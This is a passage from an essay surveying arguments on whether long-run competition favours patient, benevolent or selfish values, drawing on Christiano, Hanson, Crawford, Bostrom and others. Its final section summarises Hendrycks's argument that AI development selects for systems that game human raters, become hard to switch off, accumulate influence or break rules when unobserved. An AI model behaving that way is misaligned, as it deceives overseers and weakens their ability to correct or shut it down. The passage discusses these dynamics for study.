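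A reader objected that agents with stable values and long plans might be less efficient than rivals with neither, and might lose to them before patience became an advantage. Christiano replied that a rival unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. He also granted that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, which his argument did not address. He thought humanity would probably manage that transition, with a probability above 50 per cent but below 90.

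### Why long views do not dominate yet

Robin Hanson's 2018 post *Long Views Are Coming* makes a prediction close to Christiano's. Hanson thinks billions of years of selection have not produced more patience because planning far ahead is very difficult. A predator's brain plans over part of a chase. Farmers needed a lot of cultural selection before they reliably saved grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years but usually fail at anything much larger or longer. Hanson expects competition to keep extending this range until units that can plan over very long periods (nations, firms, religions, families or something new) have enough of an advantage to dominate. He calls the date when this happens "Long View Day", and he repeated the prediction two years later in *Abstract Views Are Coming*.

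In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson considers evidence that people today are not patient. Returns on investment have long been well above the rate of economic growth, so any institution that lasted and reinvested its income could have bought influence over the future cheaply, but hardly any have done so. One possible explanation is that genes still set people's discount rates, as some biological models of time preference imply. Another is that people plan so badly, and steal so readily, that cultures have learned not to trust them with large accumulations of wealth. Hanson prefers a third explanation, that cultures are slow to learn. About 8 per cent of world output goes into projects costing over a billion dollars each, and these usually run late, go over budget and lose money on balance. Families that grow rich often fail to pass on the habits that made them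 rich.

Part of the problem is that long-term planners are hard to hold accountable. A manager whose five-year plan fails may lose his job, but someone who writes a bad fifty-year plan can have a long career before anyone discovers the mistake. Hanson suggests experimenting with long-term prediction markets, in which people bet on distant outcomes. If nothing makes ordinary humans plan for the long term, he would consider freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting selection favour those whose assets grow best. He worries about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people, but he fears that otherwise everyone will neglect the future.

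Hanson's claim is more modest than Christiano's. He thinks somebody will look after the future, but he allows for fights over its direction and expects descendants to value reproduction itself. His examples of cultures that already make short-term sacrifices for long-term gains are not reassuring about motives either. They include religious and ideological movements, which put effort into converting outsiders and indoctrinating the young, and farming societies that promoted fertility and war.

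### Two investors

Wealth provides the simplest example of how patience could spread, because the calculation needs no assumptions about birth rates or persuasion. Suppose two investors have logarithmic utility, which means that a 1 per cent rise in spending adds the same satisfaction at any level of wealth. One discounts future satisfaction at 1 per cent a year and the other at 3 per cent. Each does best by spending a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, equal to their discount rate. If both earn a return of $r$, the patient investor's wealth grows at $r-0.01$ and the impatient one's at $r-0.03$. The ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the impatient one's therefore grows at 2 per cent a year, whatever the return.

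If the patient investor starts with 1 per cent of the total, the ratio is 1 to 99, and it reaches 1 to 1 after

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{0.02} \approx 230 \text{ years}.$$

| Years | Patient investor's share of wealth | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 36% | 16% |
| 230 | 50% | 25% |
| 300 | 80% | 58% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 99% |

Patient investors gain a larger share of wealth only while they hold off spending, so their share of spending lags behind. Someone who saves out of a fear of poverty does as well as someone who saves for the sake of posterity, and both overtake a longtermist who spends heavily on preventing disasters now. According to an exchange about *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, an organisation must avoid value drift and keep its spending rate below its rate of return minus the economy's growth rate to gain a growing share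 of the world's resources. For example, an endowment that earns 5 per cent in an economy growing at 2 per cent must spend less than 3 per cent of its funds a year.

Value drift is a serious obstacle for families. Over a generation of 25 years, the patient investor's wealth grows by a factor of about 1.65 relative to the other's. While patient fortunes are a small part of total wealth, their share grows only if fewer than 39 per cent of them pass to impatient heirs in each generation. In the German household survey described earlier, the link between parents' and children's patience was around 0.2. If that figure applied to the heirs of fortunes, about four in five patient fortunes would pass to people no more patient than average, and the patient share of wealth would not grow. Selection of this kind therefore needs a more reliable way to preserve the investor's purpose than leaving the money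 to family, such as a well-drafted trust or, as Christiano supposed, a machine.

### When markets reward patience

Investors also differ in how well they predict the future. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome at every date, discount factors and beliefs alone determine which investors survive. An investor survives if their consumption does not shrink permanently towards zero.

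The proof is short for logarithmic utility. Such investors divide their savings among possible outcomes in proportion to how likely each seems to them. Write $\beta_i$ for investor $i$'s discount factor, the weight on next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, which is about 0.97 for someone who discounts at 3 per cent. Let $\pi_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$ and $q_{ik}$ the probability that investor $i$ gives it. When outcome $k$ occurs, the ratio of $i$'s wealth to $j$'s changes by a factor of $\beta_i q_{ik}/\beta_j q_{jk}$. The average logarithm of this factor is $s_i - s_j$, where

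$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{\pi_k}{q_{ik}}.$$

In a later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) call $s_i$ the survival index. The sum in this index is zero for an investor with correct beliefs and positive for anyone else, so mistaken beliefs lower the index, as impatience does. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

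Suppose investors can bet on a fair coin toss each year, and the patient investor from the example thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance. Relative to the wealth of a rival who knows the true odds, this investor's wealth is multiplied by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, a loss of about 2 per cent a year, which cancels the advantage of discounting at 1 per cent instead of 3. If the investor instead thinks the chance is 55 per cent, the loss is only half a per cent a year. The investor still takes over, but needs about 307 years instead of 230 to reach half of the wealth.

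If two equally patient investors both revise their beliefs correctly as evidence comes in, the one with more unknown quantities to estimate learns more slowly, and that investor's share of the market's wealth tends towards zero. This happens far more slowly than when investors differ in patience. With one extra quantity to estimate, an investor's relative wealth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of elapsed time, whereas impatience shrinks it exponentially.

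In these results, accuracy and patience both help, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that careful, far-sighted people will prevail. But the results depend on conditions that may not hold over centuries.

Blume and Easley's original result assumes that total output stays within fixed bounds. In an economy that keeps growing, survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when the value falls faster. Someone with a high $\gamma$ who expects to be richer later has little reason to save, however much they care about later years. With growth at rate $g$, the surviving investor has the lowest sum of the discount rate, $\gamma g$ and a penalty for mistaken beliefs. Suppose growth is 2 per cent and two investors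 have accurate beliefs. One who discounts at 1 per cent with a $\gamma$ of 2 has a total of 5 per cent, the same as one who discounts at 3 per cent with a $\gamma$ of 1, so the more patient investor gains nothing on the other. Growth also favours anyone for whom the billionth dollar is worth nearly as much as the first, including a person who simply wants to own as much as possible.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that markets eliminate worse forecasters when either total output or relative risk aversion stays within bounds, but that this does not hold much more generally. According to *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with persistently and badly mistaken beliefs to dominate. When preferences are identical, investors with mistaken beliefs eventually lose, but the process is "excessively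 slow" in calibrations of the model.

Incomplete markets can even reverse the outcome. If some traders are too optimistic about an asset, they bid up its price and so lower its return. A trader who understands this may sensibly spend more now and save less, and will then lose wealth to the optimists, who save too much. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, describe a case where such an optimist comes to dominate. Actual markets for the distant future are very incomplete. Nobody can buy insurance against a famine in 2400, or a share in a company that someone will found in 2300.

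### Adding fanatics

The two investors differ only in when they want to consume, but people who care about the distant future also differ in what they want to happen in it. Crawford's main objection to Christiano is that some of them want terrible things. Crawford models three groups. "Aligned longtermists" have values Christiano would roughly accept, "shorttermists" care little about the future, and fanatics care about it a great deal and would shape it according to an extreme religion, a political creed or a belief in racial supremacy. Each group grows according to the replicator equation.

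Without fanatics, the model supports Christiano's argument. Aligned longtermists begin as 1 per cent of the population, with a growth rate of 1.1 per time step against the shorttermists' 1, and eventually approach 100 per cent. Under Crawford's equation, they take about 16.5 steps to reach 5 per cent, although he writes that they do so within 7. Going from 1 to 5 per cent raises the ratio of aligned longtermists to shorttermists from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of 5.2, which takes $\ln(5.2)/0.1$ steps at a gap in growth rates of 0.1. After 7 steps they are still only 2 per cent. His other example, with growth 50 per cent faster, does follow from the equation, and they pass 10 per cent by step 5 and reach 60 per cent by step 10. The error doesn't change the eventual outcome, but it means that reaching 5 per cent takes more than twice as long as he writes, or about 165 years instead of 70 if a step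 is a decade.

Crawford then adds one group of fanatics, who start at 0.2 per cent and grow at 1.8 per step. Aligned longtermists now grow at 1.5 and shorttermists at 1.

| Step | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 8.4 | 20.1% | 49.9% | 30.0% |
| 15 | 5.2% | 94.5% | 0.3% |

The aligned longtermists' share of the population rises at first, but the fanatics are pulling up the average growth rate. That average passes 1.5 at about step 8.4, when the aligned longtermists make up 20 per cent of the population. Their share falls from then on, even though they still grow faster than the shorttermists.

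The outcome depends on a permanent gap in growth rates, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to sustain one. He finds it equally implausible that aligned longtermists would always outgrow every such group. One of his variants falls between these extremes. Aligned longtermists start at 5 per cent and grow steadily at 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start at 9.5 per cent each and take turns growing at 2 for one step while the other nine grow at 0.8. Some fanatical group is growing faster than the aligned longtermists at every step, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, so the aligned longtermists overtake them all. A movement that spreads quickly in a crisis and then collapses is therefore less dangerous in the long run than a slower one that keeps its members.

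It is hard to say which kind of fanatic has been most common in history. Crawford's examples include the Crusades and Inquisitions, Nazism in the 1930s and 1940s, and Maoism in the 1960s and 1970s, all of which grew quickly where people were frightened and wanted a strong group identity. Nazism did not last, but Christian and Islamic movements have retained members for many centuries. However, Crawford suggests that impartial concern has a natural appeal, at least in peaceful and prosperous times, and that people who hold such values are currently closer to the forefront of technology. He doubts that this lead will last, since fanatics can adopt new technology too and would be less hesitant to use it drastically.

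### From numbers to influence

A group's influence is its size multiplied by the influence of its average member, so a small group can still have a great deal. Crawford thinks aligned longtermists may have more influence per member because they reason better about evidence and are readier to compromise. Blume and Easley's index supports the first reason, because a fanatic who bets on a false prophecy loses money to people with more accurate beliefs. But fanatics can also gain power outside markets. They are more willing to seize it by force and silence dissenters, and once they have done so they no longer need to forecast well.

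Crawford also argues that aligned longtermists might lose to plain shorttermists. Aligned longtermists are more aware of how much is at stake, how uncertain the consequences of radical action are, and that their own values may be mistaken. This makes them reluctant to do anything drastic, such as permanently setting the values of future institutions. A politician who wants only to win the next election lacks these reasons for caution, and may change laws and institutions in ways that last for generations. Crawford suggests, for example, that Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

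This objection is weaker than the one about fanatics. Shorttermists affect the distant future as a side effect of other aims, and these separate side effects need not push in any consistent direction. Over many generations, people who keep steering towards one outcome should usually have more control over it than people who don't. The exception is an early accident that nobody can undo, in which case aligned longtermists could lose their influence by being cautious.

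Even if aligned longtermists gained sole control, they might fail. They would be trying to influence the very distant future under what Crawford calls deep uncertainty, where nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities. They might build a powerful AI that turns out not to share their values, or one that shares them but carries out a plan they would have rejected after more thought. They might also come into conflict with aliens. Fanatics could fail too, but Crawford does not find this reassuring, because a future can go badly in many ways and well in relatively few. He concludes that nobody should be confident either way about whether the future will be good.

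### Whether patient values are benevolent

Christiano's optimism depends largely on his guess that long-range values are mostly decent, for which he gave little evidence. The fullest test of that guess so far is *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change society. The essay accepts much of his mechanism. Altruists may save more, since saving lets them help more people later, and they may have more children for similar reasons. Over a long enough period, people's free choices about saving and fertility could therefore favour altruistic values.

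But the mechanism favours anyone who does not discount the future, whatever the reason. Christiano expected self-interest to fade because people die, but a person who could live for a million years, or who counted a series of copies as himself, could be entirely selfish and as patient as any philanthropist. Forethought gives further examples of selfish desires that even a large fortune would not satisfy, such as owning galaxies as collector's items, building ever more shrines to oneself, or having bigger art installations than a rival. People who follow a misguided ideology can be just as patient.

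Wealth might still make people more generous. Most people want comforts for themselves and, to a lesser extent, want others to do well. The desire for comforts has limits, so a sufficiently rich person might spend almost everything on helping others. Present-day billionaires' giving offers little support for this. Their combined wealth is about $16 trillion, which at a real return of 5 per cent would yield $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. Within rich countries, the share of income that people give may even fall as wealth rises. Future technology will also offer far more ways to spend money on oneself. Billionaires' current giving is only weak evidence about patient people, though, since a billionaire who intended to give later would look equally ungenerous today.

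Christiano also expected reflection to bring people's values closer together. The essay replies that people agree now mainly because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences can both support curing malaria. But given the resources of a galaxy, the first might fill it with minds in undifferentiated bliss that want hardly anything, which the second would consider close to worthless. People also currently have strong social reasons to conform and have done very little moral reflection, so their views have had no chance to move far apart.

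How much this matters depends on how good a near miss would be. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, so patient people with slightly different values could each think the others' future would waste nearly all the value it could have had. Christiano's factor of 10 implies that a near miss would lose much less. The two views are closer than they look, though. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, earlier put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1 per cent of what it might be, but now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, a shortfall by a factor of 10 to 20. His figure and Christiano's do not measure quite the same thing. Christiano took his as grounds for optimism, while MacAskill takes his as a reason to work on improving the future as well as on survival.

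Bargaining could make up for some of the disagreement, as Christiano hoped. People with ordinary tastes might be happy with the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to those who want to create as many happy lives as possible. Trade could also give patient people control much sooner than saving does. Someone who discounts at 3 per cent a year values a dollar's worth of benefit 300 years from now at about a hundredth of a cent, while someone who discounts at 1 per cent values it at 5 cents. The impatient should be glad to sell their claims on the distant future for almost nothing. Another of the essay's objections is that the most important decisions may come too soon for slow differences in growth to matter. Trade could partly answer this if such claims are for sale when people make those decisions.

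However, selection for patience would remove the people who are easiest to bargain with. The largest gains from trade come when one side wants resources now and the other wants them later, or when one side is satisfied with a limited amount and the other always wants more. If the survivors all care equally about every century and all want as much as they can get, they have far less to offer one another. In the essay's example, worshippers of two rival gods may find it harder to agree on the use of a temple than either group would with an environmentalist.

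It also makes a rough guess that if one person in $N$ has altruistic preferences, perhaps ten in $N$ do among people whose wants grow in step with their resources, the group that patience and wealth favour. If altruists start as one person in a thousand, they would still be only one in a hundred of that group, and the other 99 would have different plans for the same resources. Some of those others might also use threats. A person who cares about animals will give up a good deal to stop someone else from mistreating them, and a rival who does not care can exploit this. Benevolent people are less likely to make such threats themselves, so they could lose much of what their patience had gained them, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

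## The argument that competition removes costly values

Christiano's patient altruists put off most of their spending, but they plan to spend eventually on happy people or whatever else they value. When they start, a rival who wants only growth will keep growing. If the competition never ends, altruists must either fall behind such rivals or postpone their aims forever.

Pessimists generalise from this. They argue that whatever doesn't help an agent persist or multiply uses up time, energy or matter that a rival could put into multiplying, so long competition removes it. Sol Spiegelman's test-tube experiments in the 1960s are a simple example. His team moved a virus's RNA from tube to tube, where it had everything it needed for copying but less and less time to multiply. The RNA no longer had to infect bacteria, and shorter molecules copied faster. After 74 transfers it had lost more than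 four-fifths of its length. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) makes the comparison with AI, arguing that systems free to ignore human life and property may beat systems that have to respect them.

### All work and no play

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined two ways minds might lose the qualities people value in them. In both, people have become software that anyone with the hardware can copy and edit.

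In one scenario, minds outsource more and more of their thinking. A specialised program does arithmetic better than a person, so people stop doing arithmetic themselves, and later they hand over language and personal decisions. Eventually the most productive arrangements are collections of such programs with no person among them. If consciousness depends on a way of organising thought that isn't the most efficient, it disappears, and the economy could go on producing remarkable things with nobody there to enjoy them.

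In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but give up humour, games, art, dancing and friendship. People evolved a taste for these things because they were useful, or came along with something useful. They may stop being useful, and the fittest mind may be one that does dull, repetitive work without a break. Suppose, as in Shulman's account of brain emulations, that copying has driven wages down to the cost of renting hardware. An emulation that spends 5 per cent of its time playing can't pay its rent unless play makes it at least 5 per cent more productive the rest of the time.

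Bostrom presented these as possibilities, not forecasts. They depend on whether a mind can lose what makes it valuable and still be useful. If flexible intelligence requires consciousness, or good work requires play, selection will preserve the valuable trait along with the useful one.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014) made the argument more general in *Meditations on Moloch*. He argued that whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing some other value, those who sacrifice it win, the rest copy them or fail, and eventually everyone loses the value. Alexander lists spare resources, physical limits and coordination among the things that have held this process back. For example, a firm with money to spare can treat its workers well, and even a firm that treats them badly has to let them sleep. Alexander expects technology to weaken these restraints. An employer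 of emulations, for instance, could delete a tired worker and start a rested copy.

### The race outward

Space colonisation would give competition far more time and room. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how colonists would behave after spreading outwards for so long that only the fastest remained at the frontier. Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens, but the model applies equally to human descendants.

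A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Technology has stopped improving. Colonists have different preferences, and each colony is free to act on its own.

Suppose a colony grows for $s$ years, accumulates resources $R(s)$, and spends them all on seeds that cost $C$ each. If $A(x)$ seeds have to set out for one to survive a journey of distance $x$, the number of survivors is

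$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C\,A(x)}.$$

At speed $v$ the flight takes $x/v$ years, so a generation lasts $T = s + x/v$ years and the lineage advances at an average speed of $x/T$. The lineage in front is the one with the highest $x/T$ that still replaces itself, which requires $G \ge 1$. At the frontier $G$ is exactly 1, because if colonies there regularly produced two survivors, some lineage could launch slightly earlier or fly slightly farther, still replace itself, and pull ahead.

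An example with invented numbers shows how this affects values. Suppose that a colony that has grown for $s$ years can build $(s/10)^3$ seeds, that the seeds fly at half the speed of light, and that about 37 per cent of them survive each five light-years of travel. Each row of the table gives the distance at which exactly one seed survives.

| Strategy | Years before launch | Seeds | Distance (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed (% of light speed) |
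|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch early | 20 | 8 | 10.4 | 40.8 | 25.5 |
| Fastest possible | 27.2 | 20 | 15 | 57.2 | 26.2 |
| Launch late | 40 | 64 | 20.8 | 81.6 | 25.5 |
| Spend a tenth on other things | 28.2 | 20 | 15 | 58.2 | 25.8 |
| Spend half on other things | 34.3 | 20 | 15 | 64.3 | 23.3 |

A lineage that spends a tenth of its resources on music, or on giving people good lives, needs an extra year to build its 20 seeds and advances 1.7 per cent more slowly. When the leaders have covered 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, it is about 1,700 light-years behind and they have already taken the best oases in its path. Spending half its resources on things other than expansion slows it by only 11 per cent, but any slowdown is enough for it to lose its place at the frontier.

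Hanson found that frontier colonists would have infinite patience about investments whose returns keep pace with the advancing wave. Only their position relative to the wave matters to them, so they would value a colony at the front in a million years as much as one there today. This agrees with Christiano's view that competition can select for patience. But these colonists care about the future only at the frontier, and would strip an oasis of its resources without concern for what happens there after they leave.

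They would also waste a great deal. In the example, each oasis uses up everything it has to found one new colony, and 19 of its 20 seeds perish on the way. Resources that take a long time to exploit go unused because no colonist will wait for them. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash and leaves the thick trunks standing. He suggests that such a wave might already have passed Earth. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that the matter around each star intercepts less than 1 per cent of its light, as we would expect if large collectors took too long to build to be worthwhile.

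*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), a later and less technical account, describes life at the frontier as hard and almost without luxuries, though Hanson thinks the colonists "can still find value, nobility, and happiness". He also concedes that most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind the frontier, and that a lineage can leave a few settlers there with very little loss of speed, so selection acts only weakly against doing so. These settlers could develop the slower resources and hold their oases indefinitely, because an oasis is not worth the resources needed to conquer it. Their values might be almost anything that frontier lineages happened to carry with them. So even if Hanson's model is right about the frontier, costly values could survive across most of the settled volume, at least until local competition took effect.

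Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. One reason for doubt is that settlement might take fewer generations than in his example, where crossing the galaxy takes about 6,700 and selection has plenty of time to act. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and limited resources, so competition might lead to different strategies.

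### Descendants who know what they want

Humans reproduce because they want sex, food, status and the company of children, and hardly anyone consciously tries to maximise their number of descendants. In a 2021 post, *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that this will change. Evolution favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Human desires produced that behaviour in the environments where they evolved, but they do so less reliably in new ones. Contraception, for example, lets people have sex without having children. Creatures that can think abstractly would cope better with varied and changing environments if they knew that they wanted descendants and worked out how to get them. Hanson therefore expects that, with enough further evolution, they will know this. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows of.

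The prediction covers artificial descendants as well as biological ones. Hanson thinks social institutions would change how people behave, but not their underlying goal of having more descendants. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who are good at winning its approval. If whole communities reproduce as units, selection will favour members who value the reproduction of the community and its parts. People might behave very considerately in all these cases, but only as a means to that goal.

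Altruists might hope to escape this selection by spreading their values through culture. Hanson replies that people often misjudge what counts as success. For example, someone may make the colour purple more popular but neglect to pass on the habits and abilities that helped them do it. Those traits may then die out, and once they do, purple will become less popular too.

He applies the same reasoning to building a useful bridge or making a useful invention. If such acts lower the long-term reproduction of whatever led someone to do them, they will become rarer. For example, if people inclined to build bridges for the public start as a small minority and leave 1 per cent fewer descendants per generation than everyone else, their share falls to about 37 per cent of its original level after 100 generations. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer later,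 and argues that altruists should count the later loss. Civilisation could still be better off if an early bridge or vaccine does enough good before the trait behind it declines.

The part about bridges follows from the replicator equation if inheritance is faithful. The claim that descendants will consciously value reproduction also assumes that working out the best way to reproduce beats following good habits. Hanson allows that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction also happens to promote other things people value. But he doubts that anyone could preserve the right conditions for long, and thinks such an outcome might drift towards other values.

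### Why Hanson thinks present slack is temporary

Present-day people write poetry, have small families and give money to strangers, so they don't look like the products of ruthless competition. In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argues that this is because they live in an exceptional period. Economies have grown faster than populations for a few centuries, so people can hold beliefs and values that would once have ruined them. In *Dreamtime Social Games*, a 2019 follow-up, he writes that descendants will remember this era for "the human capacity to sincerely believe crazy non-adaptive things". He expects those descendants to live much closer to subsistence, as most people did before the Industrial Revolution, because some groups will keep growing faster than the economy unless a strong central power stops them.

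Wealth may also affect values much faster than selection can. Hanson argues in the same post that safety changes what people admire. Communities under threat give status to good hunters in a famine and good fighters in a war, while comfortable ones reward wit, taste and likeability, as at Versailles or Google. A return of danger could therefore make people harsher within a few years.

In a 2021 essay reprinted in *Our Motives*, Hanson proposes that modern people misjudge their rank. Ancestral humans judged it partly by how well off they were, which worked while average wealth hardly changed. Modern people are all rich by ancestral standards, so they all feel and behave like people of high rank. According to Hanson, such people are more peaceful, care about a wider circle of others, plan further ahead, and delay having children to invest in status. He thinks this one misjudgement could explain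 much of the modern decline in violence, interest rates and birth rates.

If Hanson is right, much present-day concern for strangers and for the future comes from a misfiring instinct, which evolution should slowly correct. But the evidence is weak, because the theory explains trends he already knew about, and each has other possible causes. The theory is also in slight tension with his prediction that long views will come to dominate. The two are compatible only if the patience that wealth now produces dies out and is replaced by a different kind that aids reproduction.

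### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming shows that competition can impose a way of life that leaves people worse off. It is the main historical example in Guive Assadi's paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which defines an evolutionary future as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. But they got more food from the same land, so they could support larger populations, and when growing populations came into conflict over territory, the farmers tended to win. Foragers had to move away, die or start farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody had chosen it. No one could have compared the two ways of life on behalf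 of the whole species and enforced a decision.

This supports one part of the pessimists' argument, since foragers were displaced despite their better health and nutrition. But it doesn't show that competition removes every costly value. Farming societies still had art, religion, festivals and friendship, and they cooperated on a scale that foragers had never needed. Farming practices also didn't stay dominant permanently, because the Industrial Revolution later transformed farming societies. Assadi notes that a set of practices can stay dominant indefinitely only if technology eventually stops changing what is advantageous.

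Competition might also have a lasting effect by changing what people want. If digital minds competed for centuries before gaining the ability to choose their future together, they would choose with values that competition had already altered. They might be content with a result that would have horrified their ancestors.

### Competition as the source of human values

Some people reply to the pessimists that competition can produce values that people recognise as good, because human sympathy, loyalty and love arose in creatures that had been competing for hundreds of millions of years. The first animals had no interest in art or fairness. On this view, Alexander gets the order wrong by treating human values as something that existed before competition and that competition erodes.

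Kin selection and reciprocity explain some of this, and mate choice may explain more. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *Precis of 'The mating mind'* that art, morality, language and creativity evolved largely because both sexes preferred partners who showed intelligence and good character. A display that takes time and energy can still be a net advantage if it is hard to fake. If people came to value art and kindness this way, it is wrong to treat those values only as a handicap, because they helped people compete for mates.

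Bostrom considered this reply but thought costly display might not last. Display is useful where nobody can inspect another's abilities directly. Digital minds might let a trusted auditor examine their code or test a copy, which would prove their abilities without art or generosity. Even where display survives, it need not be admirable, since rivals can advertise their wealth as effectively by destroying property as by feeding guests.

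Another argument for recognisable values is that nobody has time to calculate the consequences of every act, so minds rely on values learned in advance, such as a dislike of cheating. If future minds face the same limits on thinking, and many of them have to work together, they may develop something like human decency. This contradicts Hanson's prediction that minds explicitly pursuing descendants will win. A partner who is honest by habit may also be easier to trust than one who recalculates each time whether honesty is still worthwhile. But faster minds with better models of the world would need fewer such shortcuts. They might still cooperate often, though not in a way that resembles human morality.

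The main objection to this reply is that competition produced decency chiefly among parties of similar power. Humans who cheated or attacked one another risked retaliation and lost useful partners. But humans keep billions of other animals in conditions they would consider monstrous for people. Reciprocity doesn't protect hens, because they can't repay kindness or punish cruelty. Some people care about hens, which shows that sympathy can extend beyond those who can return it, but this hasn't been enough to stop factory farming.

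Advanced minds might differ in power far more than any two humans do, because some could run thousands of times faster or in millions of copies. The most powerful might then cooperate with each other and treat everyone else as humans treat livestock. People who expect competition to produce good values therefore need to explain either why power will stay fairly equal or why the powerful will care about the weak.

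### Scarcity and the speed of technical change

Selection can occur without scarcity, but scarcity determines whether the slower-growing type becomes a minority or disappears. In the earlier example of two groups whose wealth grew at 1 and 2 per cent a year, the slower group lost nearly all its share of total wealth but still became far richer, so its members could have spent generously on whatever they liked. Once total resources stop growing, the faster group can expand only by taking resources from the slower one.

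Pessimists must therefore assume that resources will stop growing but population will not. The first assumption is very plausible, because output can hardly grow by a factor of $10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. That much growth would take about 266 doublings, or about 4,000 years at the present rate of one doubling every 15 years or so. Hanson thinks the economy might begin to double every two weeks within this century, and at that rate this growth would take about ten years.

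The second assumption is less secure. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows exponentially while food supplies grow only linearly, so population must eventually outgrow food and leave people poor. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux accepts that this conclusion follows from the premises, but he thinks the premises are the problem. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown rich. Digital minds fit Malthus's premises better, because someone who owns hardware can fill it with copies as soon as it is profitable.

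The pace of technical change matters because selection takes time. A custom that raises its followers' growth rate by 1 percentage point a year takes about 920 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of a population. Few customs in modern times have kept the same advantage for nearly that long. Assadi suggests that technology has changed too quickly for the best practices at any one level to take over before the next level arrives. This might explain why countries can keep policies that seem to make them less competitive, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If technology stagnates, the best practices may have time to take over.

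Hanson's colonists live in such a stagnant world. While the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, a later, better-equipped expedition can overrun colonists who leave early. A head start becomes permanent only when progress slows. Optimists who rely on technical change must therefore assume that it will continue for as long as competition does.

Those who expect technological change to keep disrupting selection must also assume that it will stay fast relative to reproduction. A human generation lasts about 25 years, so a few decades of new inventions can upset any trend in values before it has gone far. Software, however, could copy itself daily. A variant whose daily growth rate was 1 percentage point higher than its rivals' would go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about two and a half years. Even at today's pace of change, a technology can stay much the same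 for that long.

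## Whether AI development selects for selfish systems

Developers copy, modify and discard AI models far faster than humans raise children. A company trains a model, sells access to it, and within months replaces it with a successor that reuses much of its data and design. If selection can change values within a few years anywhere, it is most likely to do so in AI.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development will probably select for selfish systems, including the most influential ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to weaken attempts to design AI for safety, so that which systems survive depends more on selection than on designers' intentions. He also thinks selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and that the special circumstances that favour altruism won't exist between AIs and humans.

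### How competition would act on AI systems

AI development easily meets Lewontin's three conditions. Companies, armies and private users adapt general models in different ways, and even models trained from scratch inherit designs, data and training environments that worked before.

The same is true of web browsers, as Hendrycks points out, and people don't fear them. He is concerned about the traits that might help an AI spread. Being useful is one of them, but a system can also spread by only seeming useful. Human raters reward answers they believe are right, so a model that knows more than they do can sometimes get more reward by repeating their mistakes than by correcting them. A model that runs much of a firm's daily business is harder to switch off, so it tends to last longer. A model that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it.

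Moral constraints could put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, plus some illegal things that are occasionally profitable. Hendrycks expects it to outcompete the other on average. But this assumes that nobody can tell the two apart. If clients prefer an AI that they know will never cheat them, or if courts impose penalties larger than the gains, the stricter rule may be more profitable.

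War could push leaders to take risks knowingly. In Hendrycks's example, leaders may accept what they estimate is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI weapons by making the weapons more autonomous, because they estimate a 100 per cent chance of losing the war if the enemy does this and they don't.

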